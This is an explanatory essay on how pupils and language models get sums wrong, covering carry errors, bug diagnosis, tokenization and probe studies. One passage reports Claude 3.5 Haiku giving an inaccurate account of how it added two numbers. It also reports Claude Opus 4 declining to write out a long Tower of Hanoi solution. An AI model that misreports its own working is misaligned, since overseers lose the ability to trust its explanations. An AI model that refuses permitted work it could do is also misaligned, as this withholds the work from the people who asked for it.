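# Arithmetic errors in people and language models, and what makes mathematics reliable

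## A person's wrong sum and a language model's wrong sum

An arithmetic error is a wrong answer to a calculation that has one right answer. Both people and language models make such errors. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text by repeatedly choosing the next small piece from probabilities learned in training. Researchers disagree about whether people and language models fail in the same way. This matters beyond arithmetic because people built mathematics, whose results mathematicians largely agree on, despite making mistakes, and language models can now write text that reads like mathematics.

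To find that 4,867 + 3,135 = 8,002, a pupil works from right to left. In each column the pupil adds the two digits and any carry from the previous column, writes the last digit of the total, and carries 1 if the total is 10 or more.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 6 + 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 8 + 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
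| Thousands | 4 + 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Each step of the method depends only on the column's two digits and the incoming carry, as *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) points out. A pupil who loses track of the carries can work them out from the written digits. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of machine addition, gives the rule for a column whose two digits add up to nine. A 0 underneath shows that the column passed a carry to the next one, and a 9 shows that it did not.

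The two middle columns make this sum awkward because the digits in each add up to 9. Digits that add up to 8 or less never send a carry, and digits that add up to 10 or more always do, but digits that add up to 9 send one only if they receive one. The leading digit of the answer therefore depends on 7 + 5 in the ones column. If the final 5 were a 2, the answer would be 7,999, and every digit would be different. A column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10 is a close carry, because an error of one can change whether it sends a carry. Both middle columns in this sum are close carries.

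### Writing the answer from the left

Most language models write from left to right. As the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains, a model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the computation.

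Suppose the text so far is the sum, up to the equals sign. A model that works digit by digit must write an 8 or a 7 before it has written anything for the three columns that decide between them. It has all the digits of the question as input, but it must work out the carry from the last column to the first in a single run of the network, without writing down any steps. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) makes the same point with 555 + 448 = 1003, and describes models that learned to work out the whole chain of carries by the time they reached the equals sign. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, also say that current network designs can generally represent basic arithmetic exactly.

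Writing the answer from left to right makes addition harder to learn, but not impossible. In the experiments of *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, accuracy stalled a little above 85% when small models wrote the first digit first, while models trained to write the last digit first learned to add three-digit numbers perfectly. The difficulty is not inherent to neural networks, since masked diffusion models, the subject of *The Confidence Shortcut*, can fill in an answer in other orders, including units first.

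Sampling makes a model's answer partly a matter of chance. Suppose a model gives the correct first digit, 8, a probability of 0.7 and gives 7 a probability of 0.3. Over many attempts, it will start with 7 about three times in ten, and the rest of its answer will continue from that wrong digit. A setting that always takes the most probable token would produce the 8 every time, but if the two probabilities were swapped, it would produce the 7 every time.

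A token can also contain several digits. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Without commas, 4867 becomes 486 and 7, and 3135 becomes 313 and 5, so the model has to begin its answer with 799 or 800, depending on whether it accounts for the carry from 7 + 5. With commas, the numbers split into 4 and 867, and 3 and 135, so the groups line up by place value. Adding commas alone raised accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. The closest human error is probably a pupil's failure to line up the columns.

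### Written steps, tools and proofs

A model can get around the problem by writing out its reasoning before it answers. For example, it writes that 7 + 5 is 12, puts down 2, carries 1, and continues to the left, so that every carry is in the text before the answer begins. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce long ones. However, the model can produce a wrong token at any of the extra steps.

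A model can also get around the problem by using a tool. It writes a line of code or a request to a calculator, and a separate program does the sum and returns the result to the text. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and it stayed accurate on long additions where the models without code became less accurate. Its remaining errors came when it skipped the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

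Mathematicians, too, can have a program do part of their checking. An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that is meant to convince experts and leaves out routine steps. To show informally that two odd numbers have an even sum, one can write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and note that they add up to 2(a + b + 1). In a formal proof of the same result, every step follows a stated rule, including the regrouping of terms that the informal proof skips. A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, describes the proof assistant Lean as a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

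Current systems can therefore pass a long sum to a calculator, and weak unaided arithmetic has not kept them out of advanced mathematics. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worked with Claude in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that the Lean community confirmed the proof. Unaided sums are still useful for studying failure because the right answer is known and an investigator can trace an error to a column. Bie and colleagues study them for this reason, to help understand failures that are harder to see elsewhere.

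### Does a wrong sum show that a model does not calculate?

In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a large language model "never induces" an algorithm for multiplication. His evidence is MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, and a smaller share as the numbers grew. A pocket calculator gets them all right because its makers built in the algorithm. On his view, the model does well on problems close to those it has met and badly on the rest.

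The usual reply is that people make mistakes too. An early version appeared on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, which reports a five-year-old's answers to Marcus's test questions and argues that people, too, have only messy habits of thought that approximate the ideal when they work well. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* makes the case at greater length, in answer to a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, who had asked models to write out solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. The models failed as the stacks grew, and the researchers took this as a sign of fundamental limits on reasoning. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* replies that its author would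 almost certainly make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves by hand, and would write a script instead, so the Apple paper's logic would imply that the author cannot reason either.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus grants that people fail at such tasks but denies that this excuses the machine. He argues that people invented calculators because they are bad at long calculations, and that an artificial general intelligence should not forget to "carry the one" just because people sometimes do. He adds that human failures often come from a lack of memory, while computers have plenty of it. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he compares letting the model write code to letting a student use software in a calculus exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* asks in return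 why anyone should judge a model without the tools that ordinary chat applications supply.

The reply does refute the inference from "it gets sums wrong" alone to "it does not calculate", since the same reasoning would imply that no bookkeeper calculates. Marcus's remark about calculators concerns what engineers ought to build, not what the errors reveal about the process behind them. The MathGLM argument is better because it rests on a pattern of errors, not just their existence. But falling accuracy on longer problems is weak evidence. A clerk who always uses the correct method, but makes a random mistake in one column out of a hundred, will get about 82% of twenty-column sums right and only about 60% of fifty-column sums.

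The failure of a similar argument about grammar is also a reason for caution. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) recalls that people once argued that language depends on rules and neural networks are bad at learning rules, so neural networks would be bad at language. Language models became fluent anyway, so at least one of those premises was wrong.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) make a testable case for the difference. They argue that human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and increase with fatigue, and that people often admit when they don't know something. AI mistakes come at seemingly random times, "without any clustering around particular topics", and the model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Schneier and Sanders qualify this contrast, noting for instance that rewording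 a question changes people's answers as well as models'. Their claim is about topics in general. If it also held for addition, we would expect a model to get digits wrong in easy columns about as often as at close carries, and to show no sign of doubt.

### Four questions that the dispute runs together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one: how often errors occur, what causes them, whether the person or model that made them can detect them, and whether others can remove them.

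A fair comparison of error rates between people and language models has to hold the length of the numbers, the time and the aids constant. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* cites a test by Yuntian Deng in which the model o1-mini got all of the four-digit by four-digit products right, and 69.2% of the products of six-digit and eight-digit numbers. Teachers don't give nine-year-olds the longer problems, and they would conclude that a child who got all the shorter ones right can multiply.

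Causes are harder to establish, because different causes can produce the same answer. A pupil who forgets the carry out of the units column gets 7,992 for 4,867 + 3,135, and so does a pupil who never learned to carry. Further sums are needed to tell them apart. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose a different cause for small models that write digit by digit: such a model predicts each carry from only the next column to the right, so its prediction is a guess when that column's digits add up to nine. In this sum, that applies to the carries into the thousands and the hundreds, so the model could write 8,002, which is correct, or 7,002, 7,902 or 8,902. A pupil who forgets a single carry might also write 7,002 or 7,902, but not 8,902, because writing 9 in the hundreds column leaves nothing to carry into the thousands.

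The pupil can check for an error by subtracting 3,135 from the answer and seeing whether 4,867 comes back. A model can write out the same check, but what it writes about its own working may be false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and another fixing its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the 1. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* reports that Claude Opus 4 called the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi "extremely tedious and error prone" and declined to write it out. That is some sign of doubt, but giving a general warning beforehand is very different from noticing one wrong digit afterwards. A model's internal state may also hold information that its text does not, and *Probing for Arithmetic Errors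 in Language Models* (2025) looks for it in the activations just before the model answers a three-digit sum.

Other people can correct an error that the person who made it never notices. Schneier and Sanders point to double-entry bookkeeping and appellate courts as systems that people developed to deal with human mistakes. For models, they suggest asking the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the answers, which people would find too annoying. Such a check fails if the checker makes the same mistake, as when a second pupil who never learned to carry agrees that the answer is 7,992.

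## How people get sums wrong

A pupil who calculates 352 − 168 as 216 instead of 184 may have lost track halfway, or may have correctly followed a method that doesn't work.

Psychologists distinguish these two cases. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), a review of research on human error, describes a widely used division by Donald Norman and James Reason. People make a mistake when they intend the wrong thing, and a slip or a lapse when they intend the right thing but carry it out badly. A lapse is a failure of memory. In arithmetic it is simplest to call both slips and lapses "slips", meaning departures from a procedure that the person knows and meant to follow.

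A bug is a wrong procedure that a pupil follows consistently. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) requires a diagnosis of a bug to predict not only which problems the pupil will get wrong, but also the digits of the wrong answers.

The answer 216 fits a bug called Smaller-From-Larger, in which the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top: 8 − 2 is 6, 6 − 5 is 1, and 3 − 1 is 2. A pupil with this bug will answer 463 to 524 − 187, where the correct answer is 337, but will get 745 − 213 right, because every top digit is the larger one. A pupil who just slipped on the first problem will probably get all three right the next time.

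### Finding the bug

Teachers can easily miss a bug if they mark answers only as right or wrong. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit whenever a column added up to 10 or more. For much of a school year, his teacher thought his arithmetic was random. One word problem required him to add 2,975 and 1,828. He wrote 1 for 5 + 8, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8 and 3 for 2 + 1, which gave 3,191 instead of 4,803. He did this on scratch paper, so the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, where he worked out that 8 × 6 is 48 and wrote down the 4.

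Another pupil in the same report answered 1,345 to 328 + 917, which is 100 too many. The pupil never cleared the carry after using it, and so added the 1 from the units column again in the hundreds. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child might do this by keeping the carry on their fingers and forgetting to bend them back. They conclude that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedures.

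In 1978 Brown and Burton published BUGGY, a program that looks for the faulty procedure behind a pupil's subtraction errors. It breaks subtraction into small skills, such as borrowing from a zero, and represents a bug as a small change to one of them. It then works through the test with the faulty versions and looks for one that gives the pupil's answers. Brown and Burton had data from about 1,300 pupils and 20,000 test items. A match over a whole test is unlikely to be luck. If a pupil's wrong digits were arbitrary, each would have a one in nine chance of matching the one a given bug predicts, and the chance of ten matches in a row would be about one in 3.5 billion.

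Later work used an improved program, Debuggy, to study thousands of pupils. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports 76 different subtraction bugs from this work and cites similar studies that found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

### How a pupil invents a wrong method

Pupils don't learn Smaller-From-Larger from their teachers. Brown and VanLehn proposed Repair Theory to explain why pupils have the bugs they do and not others. The theory starts with the correct method, written as a short list of rules, and deletes one to represent something the pupil has forgotten or hasn't learned yet.

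Suppose the missing rule is the one about borrowing when the top digit is too small. In 352 − 168, the pupil reaches 2 − 8 in the units column and believes it can't be done. Brown and VanLehn call this an impasse. A typical computer program would stop there, but a pupil in a test wants to finish, and so improvises a way around the impasse, called a repair. The theory includes several general-purpose repairs, and four of them apply here.

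| Repair | What the pupil does with 2 − 8 | Answer to 352 − 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Leaves the column blank and moves on | Only a 2, in the hundreds |
| Quit | Gives up on the problem | None |
| Swap | Takes 2 from 8 instead | 216 |
| Go back to counting | Reasons that taking 8 apples from 2 leaves none | 200 |

The last part of the theory is a set of critics, which are rules of thumb about what a proper sum looks like. Pupils probably pick them up by watching teachers work through examples. One is that an answer shouldn't have a blank in the middle, and another is that each column gets only one digit. If a repair would immediately break such a rule, as skipping would break the rule against blanks, the pupil rejects it and the theory predicts no bug.

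A pupil who knows only part of a procedure can get a wrong answer without ever getting stuck. When borrowing from a zero, for example, a pupil should change the zero to 9 and then take 1 from the next column to the left. A pupil who knows only the first step will calculate 207 − 128 as 179 instead of 79.

Brown and VanLehn tested the theory by running every possible deletion and repair on a computer, which produced 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were bugs they had already seen in pupils, one was a correct method, and one was so absurd that they did not believe any pupil would use it. The other ten were predictions of bugs not yet seen. There is some reason to take these predictions seriously, because only 16 of the 33 were known bugs when they first tested the theory three months earlier.

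Brown and VanLehn's list of observed bugs had 89 entries, and Repair Theory accounted for less than a quarter of them. The theory's rule against leaving a column blank was part of the problem, since some pupils do leave one blank. Brown and VanLehn found an extension that roughly doubled the coverage, but they declined to adopt it because they had chosen its conditions to fit the data. Repair Theory is best read as a good explanation of some bugs. It shows that a pupil can arrive at a strange method by reasonable steps, but it doesn't show that most pupils with bugs got them this way.

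It also doesn't explain why a pupil has a particular gap. VanLehn traces one case to the textbooks. Pupils with the bug Always-Borrow-Left always borrow from the leftmost column, so they get 166 for 365 − 109 instead of 256. All the textbooks in the study introduced borrowing using only two-column problems. In these problems the next column to the left is also the leftmost, so the examples fit both the wrong rule and the right one. In one sample, six of the 375 pupils with bugs had this one.

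### Bugs that change, and pupils without a diagnosis

Some pupils had one bug in a test and a different one a couple of days later, and a few switched bugs in the middle of a test. Brown and VanLehn wrote that their first reaction to this evidence was "shock and disbelief". They had assumed that a pupil's bug, like one in a computer program, would remain until someone fixed it.

According to Repair Theory, a pupil switches from one bug to another by choosing a different repair for the same gap in knowledge. If so, a pupil should switch only between bugs that are repairs to the same impasse. VanLehn (1985), in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, reports that a later study confirmed the surprising prediction that some bugs would replace others over short periods.

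One pupil, for example, had apparently learned to borrow from a column that was both next on the left and leftmost. In a problem with three columns, such as 365 − 109, no such column exists. On three problems in a test, the pupil didn't take the 1 from anywhere, which would give 266 for 365 − 109. On seven others the pupil took it from the leftmost column, and on two from the next column, which is correct. The pupil was guessing on those two as much as on the ones answered wrongly. VanLehn also marks slips on four of the problems. A teacher would see a mixture of right and wrong answers with no obvious pattern.

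This instability may partly explain why the diagnostic programs so often failed. Such programs worked only from the answers, and according to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992), they could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Orey and Burton compared diagnosis by error pattern with a fuller clinical assessment of what each child knew. They found the two unrelated and judged the clinical approach more appropriate.

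This seriously limits the evidence for bugs, but the other half of the children did not necessarily make random errors. Some may have had bugs missing from the catalogue. Others may have switched between repairs, which Debuggy would not recognise because it looked for one consistent procedure. Others may have made many slips. The studies establish that many pupils' errors are systematic, but how large a share remains uncertain.

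### Slips have patterns too

Research on bugs mostly set slips aside. VanLehn gives 7 − 3 = 5 as an example of a slip and notes that both experts and pupils make them. He reports the common opinion that slips come from "noise" in how people process information, and he tests his theory only on systematic errors.

Slips also follow patterns. Most adults know the multiplication table by heart, and when they get a product wrong, their answer usually belongs to a neighbouring product. Someone who misses 7 × 8 is more likely to answer 48 (6 × 8), 63 (7 × 9) or 64 (8 × 8) than 59, which is not in the table. Such an error is a slip rather than a bug, since the same person will usually answer 56 when asked again. The person seems to have searched the right part of memory but retrieved the wrong item.

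VanLehn notes that children who can't remember an arithmetic fact count instead, which shows up as long pauses in their work. Miscounting by one gives an answer that is off by one, so these errors should also be close to the right answer.

Lapses are more common when people have more to keep in mind. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) describes an experiment in which people built a spreadsheet to estimate the cost of two walls. The instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days on either type of wall, which comes to 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Omissions made up 53% of all errors in the experiment, and in almost all of them the person had left out the crew size, the number of days or the hours per day, which gives 24, 16 or 6 hours respectively. An investigator could therefore have predicted the likely wrong answers, much as one can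 with a bug, even though these people knew that two workers do twice as many hours as one.

Panko attributes the large share of omissions to the wording, which packed three numbers into two short sentences and overloaded people's memory. People can forget a carry in the same way. In mental addition, they have to remember it while adding the next two digits, and it is easy to forget because nothing on the page shows that it is missing.

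### How often people go wrong

Most measurements of human error rates count wrong results without separating slips from mistakes. For simple but nontrivial actions, such as calculating or writing a line of a program, Panko puts the usual rate at 1 to 5 errors per 100 actions. The larger studies behind this figure come from software. Weller's 1993 data, from more than 6,000 inspections of industrial code, show 1.9 errors per 100 lines, and Graden and Horsley's 1986 data, from 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T, show 3.7. In 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong. Panko gives a lower rate, 0.2% to 0.5%, for typing, which is purely mechanical.

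These rates don't transfer directly to sums, because a spreadsheet formula takes more thought than one column of an addition, and some of the errors came from misunderstanding the task. In one of the spreadsheet experiments, 45% of the errors were errors of logic, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical errors such as typing mistakes. A clerk who gets one column in a hundred wrong is at the low end of Panko's range.

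The chance of an error grows with the number of formulas in a spreadsheet, as it does with the number of columns in a sum. Panko collected intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using. The inspectors found errors in 94% of them.

The error rate also depends on the conditions. Panko reproduces a table from Swain and Guttmann (1983) of multipliers for adjusting a normal error rate. When an experienced person follows a step-by-step procedure, moderately high stress doubles the rate, and so does having too little to do. For tasks that require diagnosis and decisions, moderately high stress multiplies the rate by five for experienced people and by ten for novices. Error rates hardly fall any further after about six months of experience, and novices rarely make more than about twice as many errors as experienced people.

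### Noticing one's own errors

People catch some kinds of error far more often than others. Panko gives rough detection rates from studies of people building and testing spreadsheets: 85% to 99% for slips and lapses such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the overall model, such as leaving out something it needs. Typing errors are easier to catch because they differ from what the person meant to type, whereas a wrong formula may be exactly what they meant. Likewise, a pupil with Smaller-From-Larger who checks their work will find every column just as they intended.

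Evidence from proofreading suggests that even slips are hard to catch in sums. Readers catch about 85% to 95% of spelling errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". Almost every wrong digit in a sum resembles the second kind of error, because 216 looks as much like an answer as 184 does.

In 1984, the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood followed students' work in detail as they solved mathematics problems, to study how they caught their own errors. The students corrected many errors as they went along. Sometimes they suspected a particular error, and sometimes they had only a vague sense that something was off. At other times they rechecked a step as a precaution, without suspecting anything. Panko reports that these routine checks often turned up errors the students had not suspected. People's sense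 that something is wrong is therefore useful, but they catch more errors if they also check work that seems fine.

People can be just as slow to notice when a machine makes the error. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers programmed an on-screen calculator to give some wrong answers, then recorded whether students reported a suspicion, overrode the answer or redid the calculation. CSIRO's *Do you trust your calculator too much* gives an example in which the calculator showed 60 for 1994 − 1942 instead of 52. About one in five of the 120 students noticed anything wrong during the test, and only four said at the end that they thought the calculator was faulty. Students who were better at maths noticed more often, and students spotted errors more easily in a question about a real situation than in a bare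 equation. The experiment measured trust in a device as well as alertness, so the same students might have been more suspicious of their own working.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Panko uses a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, and they feel as confident as they would about subtracting 800 from 1,000. The ball costs five cents. If it cost ten, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Anyone who can subtract can check this, but people who feel no doubt have no particular reason to try. The error is also far from random, since so many people give the same wrong answer.

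The timing of human errors is random in the sense that nobody can say in advance which column a competent clerk will get wrong on a given afternoon. But the wrong answer is often predictable from neighbouring products in the multiplication table, a number the person had to keep in mind, or a rule a pupil never learned. A pupil with Smaller-From-Larger, who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, will get 216 for 352 − 168 each time. Repeating the subtraction won't reveal the mistake, but if the pupil can add, adding 168 to 216 will, because it gives 384 instead of 352.

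## How language models get sums wrong

A language model's wrong sums can be as predictable as a pupil's, although the patterns differ. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-rithmetic*, a February 2026 study in which Bie and colleagues tested seven systems released in 2024 and 2025 on addition. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, so each system had 10,000 sums to do. The prompt told the model to write only the answer, so it could not write out the carries.

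The marking was lenient, since a reply containing several numbers passed if any one of them was correct. Even so, every model that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits. A person calling out a 20-digit answer from the left, without a pencil, would probably struggle too, so the results are more useful for studying how models fail than for ranking them against people.

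The exception was the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which usually added the numbers with a short Python script. It still made errors, including miscopying the script's result. People often miscopy results too, and a better calculator would not prevent this.

### Shifted numbers and lost carries

Most of the wrong answers fall into two groups. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 tries.

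In a close-carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. To find these errors, Bie and colleagues looked at the first wrong digit from the left and checked whether it was off by one in the direction such a mistake would produce. For 4,867 + 3,135 = 8,002, an answer starting with 7 counts as a close-carry error, because the hundreds column adds up to 10.

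Together, these errors made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Gemma 3 27B. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. A close-carry error usually leaves most of the digits correct, but a misalignment can make nearly all of them wrong.

Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% too long and sometimes ran to thousands of digits. Pupils give up on sums, but they don't usually make this error. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) describes a related problem in Olmo-3-7B, a small open model that often never finished when it wrote out its working for six-digit sums.

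Schneier and Sanders claim that AI mistakes don't cluster around particular topics. These results are evidence against extending that claim to the columns of a sum. For each wrong answer, Bie and colleagues recorded how far off the first wrong digit was and what the column to its right added up to. By far the two most common combinations were a digit one too small when the column to its right added up to 10, and a digit one too large when that column added up to 9.

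Despite this clustering, the models' errors differ from people's. A pupil who works from the right and forgets a carry has already added up the column, and has no obvious reason to forget more often when the total is 10 than when it is 15. The models are much more likely to go wrong when the total is 10. Their errors seem to come from failing to determine whether there is a carry, rather than from losing it afterwards.

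### Numbers in groups of three

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers had a multiple of three digits. This appears to be because, like GPT-4, it splits numbers into three-digit tokens from the left, leaving a shorter token at the end if one or two digits remain. Without commas, 486713 becomes 486 and 713, while 4867135 becomes 486, 713 and 5. The token 486 stands for 486 thousands in the shorter number and 486 tens of thousands in the longer one. If the number of digits is a multiple of three, the tokens match the usual groups of thousands and millions.

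GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also showed a cycle of three in how often they misaligned numbers. Anthropic doesn't describe Claude's tokens in detail, but Bie and colleagues found that the company's token counter goes up by one for every three digits, as it would if Claude grouped digits the way GPT-5 does. When GPT-4o and Claude misaligned a number, they most often moved it by three places, or one token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use one token per digit, showed no cycle of three and typically moved a number by one place, which is also one token.

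Reading numbers one digit at a time does not solve the problem, since models that did so made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help keep numbers aligned, except when tokens of different lengths are mixed. This may be because longer tokens leave fewer pieces to line up. A 60-digit number takes 60 single-digit tokens but only 20 three-digit ones.

A pupil can also misalign numbers, but GPT-5's cycle of three comes from how its developers chose to divide text into tokens before they trained it. A model with the same training but different tokens would presumably fail on numbers of different lengths.

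### Sums with fifteen close carries

Bie and colleagues also asked whether close-carry errors are independent, meaning that an error at one close carry makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. They compared the models with a simple process that writes the answer from the left and flips a biased coin at each close carry. If each flip has a 5% chance of causing an error, the process gets a sum with 15 close carries right about 46% of the time. Its first error falls at the first close carry in 5% of sums, at the second in 4.75%, and at each later one slightly less often.

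To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries. About one column in five is a close carry, so these sums were typically about 75 digits long. They excluded other kinds of wrong answers and set each model's coin to match its overall error rate. Because they had already fitted the overall rate, the test was where the first errors fell.

The coin often predicted these positions well, especially for Gemma 3 27B. But several models went wrong at the last close carry less often than the coin predicted, and models were generally more accurate in the last few digits. This makes sense because a carry near the right-hand end depends on fewer columns, an effect that a coin that ignores position can't reproduce.

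The test compares different columns of the same sum. It gave each model each sum once, so it didn't measure whether a model would repeat a mistake on the same sum.

### A carry with noise in it

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Shape of Addition* that totals of 9 and 10 are so difficult because the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. When it rounds, a small error in the estimate can produce a wrong digit.

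For each digit of the answer, this quantity is the sum of the column totals to its right, with the nearest total divided by 10, the next by 100, the next by 1,000, and so on. Its whole-number part is the correct carry into that digit. For the first digit of the answer to 4,867 + 3,135, the three columns to the right add up to 9, 9 and 12 before any carrying. The quantity is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.012 = 1.002, so the carry is 1.

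Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate differs from the true quantity by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation, written σ, is the noise level. If the true quantity lies a distance d above the whole number below it, the chance of a wrong carry is

Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value above z. The first term is the chance of losing a carry and the second is the chance of adding one that isn't there. With an assumed noise level of 0.05, the formula gives these results for 4,867 + 3,135:

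| Digit of the answer | Carry quantity | Correct carry | Chance of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.012 = 1.002 | 1 | 48% |
| Hundreds | 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 | 1 | 34% |
| Tens | 1.2 | 1 | 0.003% |

All three digits need a carry of 1, but the model is almost as likely to get the first digit wrong as right, while it is almost certain to get the third right. Similarly, someone estimating the sum in their head can easily see that 4.9 thousand and 3.1 thousand make about 8 thousand, but will find it harder to tell whether the exact answer is just above or just below that.

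The noise level of 0.05 comes from a different task, in which Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B is a small open model from 2025 that writes one digit per token. They also found that the first and last digits of the answers departed from the general pattern. For both reasons, the 48% illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast. The noise may well be lower when there are only two numbers to add. At a noise level of 0.01, the chance of losing the carry would still be 42% for the thousands digit, but only about 2% for the hundreds digit.

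In the three-number sums, errors were common when the carry quantity was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two. The formula's curve fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit). Of the errors that Wen and colleagues classified by size at one position in the answer, 93% were off by one. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

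The noise grew quickly as the sums got longer, to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of almost 5% even halfway between two whole numbers, where the carry should be least likely to be wrong.

"Noise" here means variation in the model's estimate from one sum to another. It doesn't come from random sampling. Wen and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable token, so the same sum should get the same wrong answer each time.

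The proposal resembles that of Baeumel and colleagues, who argued that small models look only one column ahead when they predict a carry. Both accounts allow the same wrong answers for 4,867 + 3,135, but their predictions differ for a sum such as 4,803 + 3,104 = 7,907. The digits in the hundreds column again add up to 9, so a model that used only that column would be just as likely to get the first digit wrong. But the carry quantity is now 0.907, and at a noise level of 0.05 the model would wrongly carry only about 3% of the time. The fitted noise level implies that errors become rare once the carry quantity is about a tenth away from a whole number, which suggests that Qwen3-4B uses more than one column, though other models may not.

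### Reading the right digit inside a wrong answer

Wen and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that predict something from a model's internal activations. At one position in the middle of the answer, a probe identified the correct digit about 95% of the time and the incoming carry about 97%.

The first figure includes digits that the model wrote correctly, so the share of wrong digits that probes could repair is a better measure of what a model's internal state holds when it goes wrong. When Wen and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B's output with a probe's reading of the correct digit, they fixed 32% of its wrong digits and left almost 98% of its right ones unchanged. Another method combined separate readings of the column total and the carry, and overrode the model's digit if it was inconsistent with them. In its strictest form, this fixed 44% of the wrong digits but made about 6%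 of the right ones wrong. The correct digit is therefore often readable when the output is wrong, though in fewer than half of cases.

The carry was the main weakness. When Wen and colleagues supplied the true carry and took only the column total from a probe, they could fix 69% of the wrong digits. It helped little to have a probe flag suspicious digits, tell the model in words that the step looked incorrect, and have it try again. Qwen3-4B corrected fewer than one in a thousand of its wrong digits this way, and Gemma-3-4B corrected about 18%.

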